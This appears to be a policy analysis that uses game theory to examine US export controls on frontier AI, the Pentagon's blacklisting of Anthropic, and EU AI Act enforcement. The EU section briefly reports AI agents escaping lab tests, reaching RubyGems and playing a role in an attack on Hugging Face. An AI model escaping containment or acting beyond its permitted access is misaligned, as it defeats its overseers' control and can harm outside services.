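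Defenders don't need the best model for most of their work, such as sorting alerts and deciding what to patch first. But an attacker may find a flaw that their weaker model missed, and a cutoff does little to stop attackers who use stolen accounts or models they have already downloaded.

### Whether the threat remains

Just after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department can still withdraw access. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that in October it was still unclear whether the government's secret framework for reviewing new models stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

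This uncertainty gives the United States leverage even if it never issues another order. When NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, President Trump could influence which allies got the most capable models (*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates had already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. An ally that wants Mythos 5 might have to make similar concessions.

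American developers need foreign customers, which makes a long cutoff less likely. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that frontier models would be unprofitable if only Americans could use them. But the government limited foreign access in June despite the cost to Anthropic, so allies can't rely on commercial interests to protect their access.

Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States to publish its criteria, consult allies first and keep access open for allies' cyber defenders. Allies could then at least tell whether the United States was keeping its word. A promise from one president would still be weak, because the next could withdraw it. The history of satellite navigation suggests that such promises may not reassure allies. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe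 paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

### When a substitute pays for itself

If an ally cares only about avoiding losses, it should pay for a substitute when:

yearly cost < yearly chance of a cutoff × loss from a cutoff × share of the loss prevented

Suppose losing access to all American frontier models would cost a country $100 million a day. It could spend $200 million a year to run open-weight models on its own computers, which would prevent 60 percent of the loss. Or it could spend $10 billion a year to build its own frontier models, which would prevent 90 percent. The table shows how likely a cutoff must be in a given year for each option to be worthwhile.

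| Length of cutoff | Loss without a substitute | Run open-weight models | Build frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $1.8 billion | 19% | Never worthwhile |
| One year | $36.5 billion | 0.9% | 30% |

These figures are invented, but the difference in cost is realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for running existing models costs between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. A cluster of 100,000 chips for training new models costs $3 billion to $5 billion, excluding research and electricity.

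Running open-weight models, the cheaper option, also weakens the case for building a domestic model. A country that already runs them would prevent only another 30 percent of the loss by building its own. In the example, building would be worth the cost only if the country expected the probability of a year-long cutoff to be above 91 percent every year. A country might still build for other reasons, such as creating an industry.

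As in Clayton and colleagues' model, a substitute also limits what the United States can demand, even if it never cuts off access. If the resulting better terms were worth $100 million a year, the open-weight option would break even at a 9 percent yearly chance of an 18-day cutoff, instead of 19 percent. But the substitute has to be working before the dispute starts, so a supercomputer planned for 2030 would not help a government during a cutoff in 2027.

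### Four ways to improve an ally's position

**Building frontier models** would give an ally the best fallback, but it would take years, and the ally might never catch up. Britain increased its public computing power about tenfold in a year, yet a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much electricity as Britain's main AI supercomputer, which uses about 5 megawatts. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that countries that are behind may fall further back if AI begins to improve itself quickly. The United States could also hinder the effort by restricting access to chips. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so many of these projects would leave a country dependent on the US government.

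**Open-weight models** are much quicker to adopt. Once a country has downloaded one, no government can switch it off. The country does need enough chips to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China could stop its companies from releasing new ones. According to Compliance Week, this would take only a few additions to China's existing rules. The United States was also reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July. If a country lost access to new models, the ones it had already downloaded would gradually fall behind those available to attackers.

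**Pooling demand** lets allies afford a large project. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. A group can also refuse terms that its members would accept separately, as workers can when they bargain together. But the United States can offer members separate deals. Suppose five countries share a project that costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of them. Each pays 2. If one leaves for a promise of guaranteed American access, the other four pay 2.5 each and can continue. If a second leaves, the remaining three would have to pay 3.3 each, which is more than the project is worth to them, so they give up. The two that left then have no project to return to, and the United States has less reason to keep its promises to them.

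**Controlling something the United States needs** lets an ally make a dispute more damaging for the United States, though it doesn't replace the missing models. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC, but most allies have nothing comparable. Using this leverage would also hurt the country that has it. Suppose the Netherlands is losing 10 from a cutoff and could end it by stopping ASML's shipments, but would lose 30 by doing so. Its threat to stop them wouldn't be believable. If four other allies were also losing 10 each, they could together pay the Netherlands 20 or more to carry out the threat and still come out ahead, but they would need to agree on the payments beforehand. The United States could respond by withholding American parts from ASML or military help from Taiwan, and Taiwan in particular could hardly take that risk.

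For most allies, the best first step is to run open-weight models domestically and keep using American ones while they can. Pooling resources is more useful for negotiating guaranteed access than for trying to match the United States, because allies can bargain as a group long before they could finish a frontier model together.

### Security against trust

The case for the controls is that a government can restore access to a model but can't undo a cyberattack. In a government test, Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours. US officials suspected that Chinese organizations could use such models against American infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*. When officials can't immediately tell how serious a problem is, a short shutdown may be sensible even if it later proves unnecessary.

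This argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Anthropic tested eight other models, including one from Moonshot, and all could write the same attack code that Fable 5 had written for Amazon's researchers. Taking Fable 5 away from Canadians therefore did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it published the names of the models so others could check.

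The order also took a useful tool from allied cyber defenders. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. An insecure network in Germany can expose American companies that do business there, so some of the harm falls on the United States.

There is less evidence that the order drove allies to other suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised one as free of export-control risk. They say the timing was no coincidence. But a competitive model can't be trained overnight, so the order helped these companies market models they had already started building. Chinese open-weight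 models had also already been gaining users for well over a year. Long contracts and government budgets would be better evidence of a lasting change, but they take longer to appear.

The directive strengthened the US government's bargaining position with American developers, which now have more reason to accept its reviews. It also gave the government more leverage over allies until they find good substitutes, which they now have a reason to seek. Allied governments and businesses are worse off, while suppliers of open-weight models have gained a selling point. There is strong evidence of what the government ordered and when it relented, but it is much less certain whether the order made anyone safer, because officials haven't published the intelligence behind it.

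## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also pressure an AI company as its customer. In February 2026, four months before the export order, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two conditions on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. The two sides have been in court since March.

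### How a contract dispute became a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a person's approval. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

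That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. The government rejected any restrictions, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A Pentagon spokesman said publicly in February that the department had no interest in either use. If so, the conditions would barely have constrained the department at first, and the argument was over who would decide what was allowed if the military changed its mind.

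| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth bans military contractors from any business with Anthropic |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives formal notice that it is a "supply chain risk" |
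| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the measures |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court |

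A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because someone might use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts have ruled. As of November 20, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take it. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

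### What each side would have without a deal

Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, but the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so it evidently couldn't switch immediately. The delay was fairly safe for the Pentagon, because Anthropic can't alter or shut off a model once it is running on military systems, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move to another vendor.

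The other vendors were not perfect substitutes for Anthropic. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) suggests that a government could instead hold a model's weights, so that it no longer depends on the vendor's policies. Grogan also thinks open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones. But Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did much worse than the leading American models in July's hacking tests, and the Pentagon is unlikely to want a Chinese model anyway.

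The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. Losing it would hardly threaten a company that had raised $30 billion that month. The ban was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the California court that the full ban would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

| What follows a refusal | Expected revenue lost in a year |
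|---|---|
| The Pentagon buys from someone else | $100 million |
| The government announces the full ban, but a court is 75% likely to block it in time | $575 million |
| The full ban takes effect | $2 billion |

Anthropic should refuse only if giving in would cost it more than the amount in the right-hand column. The ban didn't change the agreement's value, but it made refusing up to 20 times as expensive, which lowers Anthropic's fallback payoff in Nash's formula.

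The $2 billion figure is based on Anthropic's own estimate, and the company had a reason to make the damage look large. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order had already blocked the ban by then.

### How the ban reached other customers

Hegseth's announcement covered "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military. Suppose a contractor saves 5 a year by using Claude and earns 50 a year from military contracts. It should switch to another model if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of losing those contracts because it uses Claude. It may switch even if its lawyers think the ban is illegal. The foreign company in the earlier export-control example gives up its Chinese customers for a similar reason.

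More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about their worries over the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

In court, the government described one of the two designations as a much narrower measure. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, its lawyers said that contractors could use Claude for non-military work. They could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Cautious customers may still do more than the law requires. After the appeals court upheld the other designation, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely,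 as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported.

### Why neither side could easily back down

Hegseth committed himself first, by ordering his department on January 9 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Granting Anthropic an exception after that would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 26 he announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. This put him in the position of Schelling's union leaders, who can't accept a wage they have told their members to reject. If he had given in a day later, employees, customers and regulators would have had less reason to believe Anthropic's other safety promises. Nobody can reliably estimate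 that loss in dollars, but by refusing, Anthropic showed that it valued the two conditions at more than the $100 million a year it was sure to lose, and probably much more, since Hegseth had already threatened the ban.

A commitment has to be visible to work, but the visibility of Anthropic's refusal did harm. Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, also wrote the memo that justified the designation, in which he complained that Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". A private refusal might have caused less anger, but it would have been less convincing because Anthropic could have abandoned it more easily.

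Hegseth also weakened the government's threats by saying he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Threatening to ban a product as dangerous and also to requisition it as essential makes both threats harder to believe.

According to Myerson's account of deterrence, giving in must also bring safety for a threat to work. Trump announced the ban at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Judge Lin concluded from this that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. The next supplier to face such a threat will know about that argument, which Anthropic couldn't have known about in February.

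On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, but the timing makes the designation look more like a hard bargaining tactic than a response to fear of sabotage.

### What a joint refusal would have needed

Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's conditions partly because, he said, other vendors had never raised such concerns. Suppose the Pentagon has only two good suppliers. If both insist on the conditions, the Pentagon accepts them and splits its business. If only one company drops them, it gets all the business. Each cell shows a company's own payoff.

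| | Rival insists | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | 10 | 0 |
| Drop them | 16 | 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies drop the conditions and each gets 6 instead of 10. Employees could change that if some would leave the industry in protest when their company dropped the conditions alone. Their departure would lower the company's payoff from 16 to 9 without helping its rival. The companies would then be in a trust dilemma, and both could keep the conditions if each expected the other to.

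Employees of OpenAI and Google applied some pressure of this kind by filing a court brief in support of Anthropic, though only in their personal capacities. But the Pentagon would have needed just one capable supplier to say yes. The companies would also have had to check what the others had agreed to, which is hard with military contracts. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater".

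A formal agreement to refuse might also have broken antitrust law, for the same reasons as a joint slowdown. Congress could avoid these problems by writing the two limits into law. A company would then lose no business by insisting on them.

### The security argument and the retaliation argument

The government's best argument is about hold-up, in which one party uses another's dependence to extract better terms. An army that has built its planning around one model can't replace it in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called in real time, and he saw this as a demand for a role in military decisions. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, made a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), objecting that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when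 a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses".

The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

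Lin had found similar facts much less worrying. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals because they were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with them to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation abroad, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The Pentagon also tests each new model and decides when to install it.

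Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a mission. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that a future model could contain hidden flaws. That risk is real, since testers can't try every situation, but it applies to any supplier's model. A company that resented the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet about it would arguably be more dangerous than one that published its objections.

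A difference between the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might manipulate one. An American company with openly stated limits fits the second description more easily.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which matters because the First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions. Judge Lin found that officials had done this to Anthropic, while the appeals court majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

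Timing can't show whether the government was punishing Anthropic's criticism or responding to its refusal, because Anthropic refused the terms and criticized them in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence of retaliation, since it lists Anthropic's public statements among the reasons for the designation. The breadth of the ban also suggests retaliation, because stopping a housing agency from using Claude does nothing to keep a faulty model out of a weapon. The case for retaliation is therefore strong for the measures affecting civilian agencies and contractors' private business, but weaker for the exclusion from military systems, which a worried buyer might have chosen anyway.

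### Which threats the courts allow

| Threat | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude | Legal, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it |
| Keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain | Lin struck down one designation, but the appeals court upheld the other |
| Make every federal agency stop using Claude | Lin ruled against it |
| Ban contractors from all business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down after the government conceded it had no legal basis |
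| Force Anthropic to supply Claude | Neither court had to decide |

Together, the courts have blocked the threats that would have done the most damage outside the military, but have left the Pentagon with one that is stronger than refusing to buy from Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon replied that this wouldn't keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work.

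The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), so the more damaging threats could return.

How quickly a court acts matters as well as how it finally rules. Lin first blocked the ban 27 days after Trump announced it. Anthropic could wait that long because most of its customers were still paying. In June, when the export order cut off everyone's access to its best models, Anthropic settled instead. The appeals court was less willing than Lin to step in early. In April it described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

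### What other companies can infer

A supplier can't count on keeping its conditions just because the military has accepted them. The Pentagon decided it wanted Anthropic's two limits removed even though they had been in force from the start.

Suppliers also have a new reason to keep their objections private, but under the appeals court's reasoning, even a private refusal may be enough for a designation if the Pentagon considers the disputed term essential. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic is arguing its own case, but trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

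The dispute may eventually hurt the Pentagon by discouraging AI companies from selling to it. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed people at AI companies, who found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules and preferred terms they could negotiate. A company offered a contract worth $100 million a year might now turn it down if it saw a 5 percent yearly chance of a dispute that would cost it $2 billion. If enough good suppliers stay away, the Pentagon will have fewer alternatives in the next dispute. But a large company whose customers already include military contractors can't avoid the risk by refusing to sell to the Pentagon directly.

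Companies can also see that a designation doesn't end all dealings with the government. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and Amodei signed the White House Accord four days after Anthropic lost the appeal. Different parts of the government wanted different things from Anthropic, which gave the company some room to bargain even as the Pentagon tried to exclude it.

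The dispute has strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position with AI suppliers in general, at least while the appeals ruling stands. OpenAI and other vendors gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Anthropic lost military business, but Lin's ruling protects most of its other business for now. Americans who worry about surveillance lost a limit that a private company had insisted on, and they had no say in it. The court record is strong evidence of what each side offered and threatened. There is much less evidence of how much revenue Anthropic has lost, or of whether any other company has changed its terms because of the case.

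## The European Union's AI Act and the firms it regulates

The Pentagon dealt with Anthropic as a customer, whereas the European Union deals with AI companies mainly as a lawmaker. Anyone who wants to sell AI in its 27 countries has to follow its AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. By early December it was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

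### Setting the rules before firms respond

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before responding. The leader can predict the response and choose accordingly. Regulation often works this way. In this invented example, each cell lists the regulator's payoff first and the firm's second.

| | Firm adds safeguards | Firm skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 8, 6 | 3, 4 |
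| Light enforcement | 10, 7 | 4, 10 |

Strict enforcement takes effort, so the regulator prefers light enforcement whatever the firm does. If both choose at the same time, enforcement is light, the firm skips the safeguards and the regulator gets a payoff of 4. If the regulator first commits to strict enforcement, the firm adds the safeguards and the regulator gets 8. But the regulator could then get 10 by relaxing enforcement. A firm that expects this will skip the safeguards, so moving first helps the regulator only if it can't easily reverse that commitment.

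Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, use this game to decide who should lead. They would let firms lead in everyday uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and officials can't predict the technology well. The regulator would lead in medicine, finance, self-driving cars and weapons, where a mistake may be irreversible and firms don't bear all the harm it causes. It would also lead for any system above a certain level of capability. The AI Act has a similar division, with extra duties for the most advanced models.

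The leader can also offer rewards. In the example, the regulator could keep enforcement light and pay the firm 4 to add safeguards. The firm would get 11 instead of 10, and the regulator would get 6 instead of 4, though successful strict enforcement would give the regulator more.

Zhang and colleagues' framework has one regulator and one firm, with no specific payoffs for either. It includes no worked example, and the public has no move. It also leaves out detection, although a rule has little effect on a firm that can break it unnoticed.

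### How much a fine deters

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion. If the chance of being caught and fined that much is 25 percent, the expected fine is $450 million, which deters only breaches worth less than that to the company. An early release that increased turnover by 1 percent would bring in $600 million, though only part of that would be profit.

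The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This favors fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover had tripled from $20 billion in the preceding year to $60 billion, its maximum fine would be only $600 million.

The chance of getting caught also depends on how often the regulator inspects. In an inspection game, a regulator decides whether to inspect while a firm decides whether to break the rules. Suppose a breach is worth $450 million to the firm and does $200 million of harm, which an inspection would prevent. An inspection costs $20 million and always finds a breach. The table gives payoffs in millions of dollars, with the regulator's first.

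| | Firm complies | Firm breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | -20, 0 | -20, -1,350 |
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | -200, 450 |

In the only equilibrium, the regulator inspects at random 25 percent of the time and the firm breaks the rules at random 10 percent of the time. If the firm always complied, the regulator would stop inspecting, and the firm would then break the rules. The regulator wouldn't always inspect either, because the firm would then comply and the inspections would be wasted.

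Doubling the maximum fine would not change the 10 percent breach rate. Each inspection would deter the firm more, so the regulator would inspect half as often. Halving the cost of an inspection would reduce breaches to 5 percent. The regulator would do better still by committing to inspect slightly more than 25 percent of the time. The firm would then always comply, and the regulator would spend about $5 million on average instead of losing $20 million. A fixed inspection budget could help the regulator keep that commitment when nothing seems to be wrong.

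### What the Commission can find out

Tech Policy Press reported that the rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could investigate, order corrections or impose fines. The Commission's AI Office now enforces them. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model, so companies can't safely stay silent.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the agents that had escaped from their tests. The Commission was investigating both companies by October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission would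 confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

So far the Commission has depended heavily on what companies disclose. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that OpenAI didn't file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Punishing companies that come forward could lead more of them to hide incidents. Suppose a company expects a $200 million fine if it reports an incident. If it hides the incident, it faces a 10 percent chance of a $1.8 billion fine, or $180 million on average, so hiding is cheaper. Reporting would be cheaper if it earned a large enough discount on the fine, or if the chance of discovery rose to 12 percent.

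The European Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These could help it detect violations at little cost. The Commission's AI Office has a small staff. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts can warn the office about dangerous models, and in October it held a special meeting on loss of control over AI.

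The AI Office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. If the company in the earlier example made 15 percent of its sales there, losing three months of those sales would cost it $2.25 billion in turnover, more than the maximum fine. But European customers would lose the model too, which makes the Commission less likely to carry out this threat. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had already shut down the model and was using another. He suggested that regulators might instead restrict internet access until the company had fixed the problem. That would inconvenience far fewer customers if it applied only to tests.

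### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act's text, reproduced by AGORA, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service, as well as models developed and used only for scientific research. Some lawyers argue that these exemptions put the summer's incidents beyond the Commission's reach. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired.

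Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, suggests a way to reconcile the provisions. Testing a model before anyone uses it would fall outside the Act. Once the company's own staff started using the model, the Act would apply, unless the model was only for scientific research. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and he acknowledges that the question is still open. One difficulty is that the Act defines putting a system into service partly as supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union", so a model that OpenAI uses only in California might not qualify.

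The law firm Weil concludes that models used only internally are generally exempt unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume their internal models are exempt. The question matters in the OpenAI case because a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the largest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

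The Commission's case looks strongest for a model that the developer sells or is preparing to sell in Europe, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to manage risks during development too. It looks weakest for an experimental model that is used only inside an American laboratory. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, say that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report similar ones in future.

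A court ruling on this question could affect deterrence more than a larger inspection budget. Suppose the Commission would detect half of all testing breaches and a court would be 50 percent likely to agree that the Act covers them. The chance of a fine is then 25 percent, the figure used earlier. A ruling for the Commission would raise that chance to 50 percent and deter breaches worth up to $900 million, while a ruling against it would reduce the chance to zero. The Commission and the companies therefore have a reason to settle, perhaps with better containment in exchange for no fine, but a settlement would leave other developers unsure of the law.

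If the Act covers only released models, a company can avoid some duties by not releasing its strongest model. Rivals would then know less about what it was building, which makes a joint slowdown harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. California's law has less of this problem because it explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers that already do this work for California would spend less to do the same for Europe.

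### Withholding products, seeking delay and asking for help

Companies can respond to a rule by keeping products out of the market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report in *AI regulation* that Apple and Meta both held back AI models from Europe and blamed its unpredictable regulation. This puts pressure on officials, because customers can see what they are missing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is protesting or needs more time to comply.

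Companies can also lobby for delay. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but the EU has moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The change didn't affect the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, but it makes other deadlines less believable. Suppose preparing for a rule costs a company 30, and being unprepared when it starts costs 80. Ignoring any later costs, the company should wait if it thinks another delay is more than 62.5 percent likely. If many companies wait, officials will hear that industry isn't ready and will have a reason to grant the delay. The regulator loses the advantage of moving first if it keeps postponing its rules.

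American companies can also ask their government for help. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Suppose enforcing the Act is worth $2 billion to the EU, and a tariff would cost the EU $10 billion and the United States $4 billion. The Commission should give in if it thinks enforcement has more than a 20 percent chance of leading to the tariff. But the United States would lose $4 billion to spare a company a fine of at most $1.8 billion, so the threat is believable only if it has a larger aim, such as discouraging later rules.

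Anthropic and OpenAI don't always want what the US government wants, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The administration might still defend them to show that Europe can't regulate American companies, but neither company can count on that.

### When a threat to leave is believable

A company's threat to leave Europe is believable if staying would cost it more than leaving. The table shows a hypothetical company that earns $3 billion a year in profit in Europe before the cost of a new rule.

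| What the rule requires | Yearly cost of complying | Yearly cost of refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and incident reports | $0.5 billion | $3 billion, by leaving | Comply |
| Changes to every model worldwide | $4 billion | $3 billion, by leaving | Leave |
| Extra checks on one new product | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion, by withholding it | Withhold the product |

Withholding one product is usually a more believable threat than leaving altogether, just as Schelling's aid donor could more easily threaten a small cut. A company might also leave Europe at a loss to discourage other governments from copying the rule. If eight others would copy it, each at the same cost to the company, complying everywhere would cost $4.5 billion. Leaving Europe would then be worthwhile, but only if it discouraged the others.

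The EU's bargaining power also depends on how well it could manage without the companies it regulates. If one AI developer leaves while its rivals stay, most of its customers can switch to them, and the developer loses its European market. Europe would be much worse off if all the leading American developers left, but they would probably need an agreement to do that, which could violate antitrust law. Google and Meta have withdrawn services from China, Russia, Canada and other countries over local rules, so threats to leave can be credible. But a company loses much less by withdrawing one service from a country than by giving up all its European sales.

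### How governments compete over rules

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game with three steps. First, a government regulates activity within its borders. Companies then comply, leave, or engage in regulatory arbitrage, moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates the arbitrage or extends its rules to activity abroad.

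Regulatory arbitrage is easier for digital products than for physical ones, which officials can seize at a port. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allows more, and then showed excerpts to Europeans. The AI Act tries to prevent such arbitrage by applying to foreign companies that sell in the EU. But it is still unclear whether European copyright law covers training that takes place elsewhere, so developers have a reason to train models outside Europe.

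Other governments may encourage arbitrage. Suppose a company saves 100 by moving an activity to a country with weaker rules, and pays 30 of that in local taxes and wages. The country gains 30 even if the activity causes 80 in harm elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues call this regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. They cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. In a shorter article, Lancieri and colleagues describe the Trump administration's removal of federal AI safety rules in January 2025 as a similar invitation to companies.

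They see four possible results worldwide:

| Result | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local systems | Differences are cheap to handle, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| Harmonization | Governments find differences costly and agree on common rules | Cooperation on reviewing mergers |
| One government's rules spread | Companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere | USB-C charging on iPhones |
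| Fragmentation | Governments insist on incompatible rules, whatever the cost | Content rules that led companies to leave China |

People often call the third result the Brussels effect, because the rules that spread this way are often European. Suppose a company sells in Europe and three other regions. Following a European rule everywhere would cost it 2 in each of the other regions, or 6 in total, while making a separate European version would cost 10, so it follows the rule everywhere. If following the rule cost 4 per region, the total would be 12, and the company would make a separate version.

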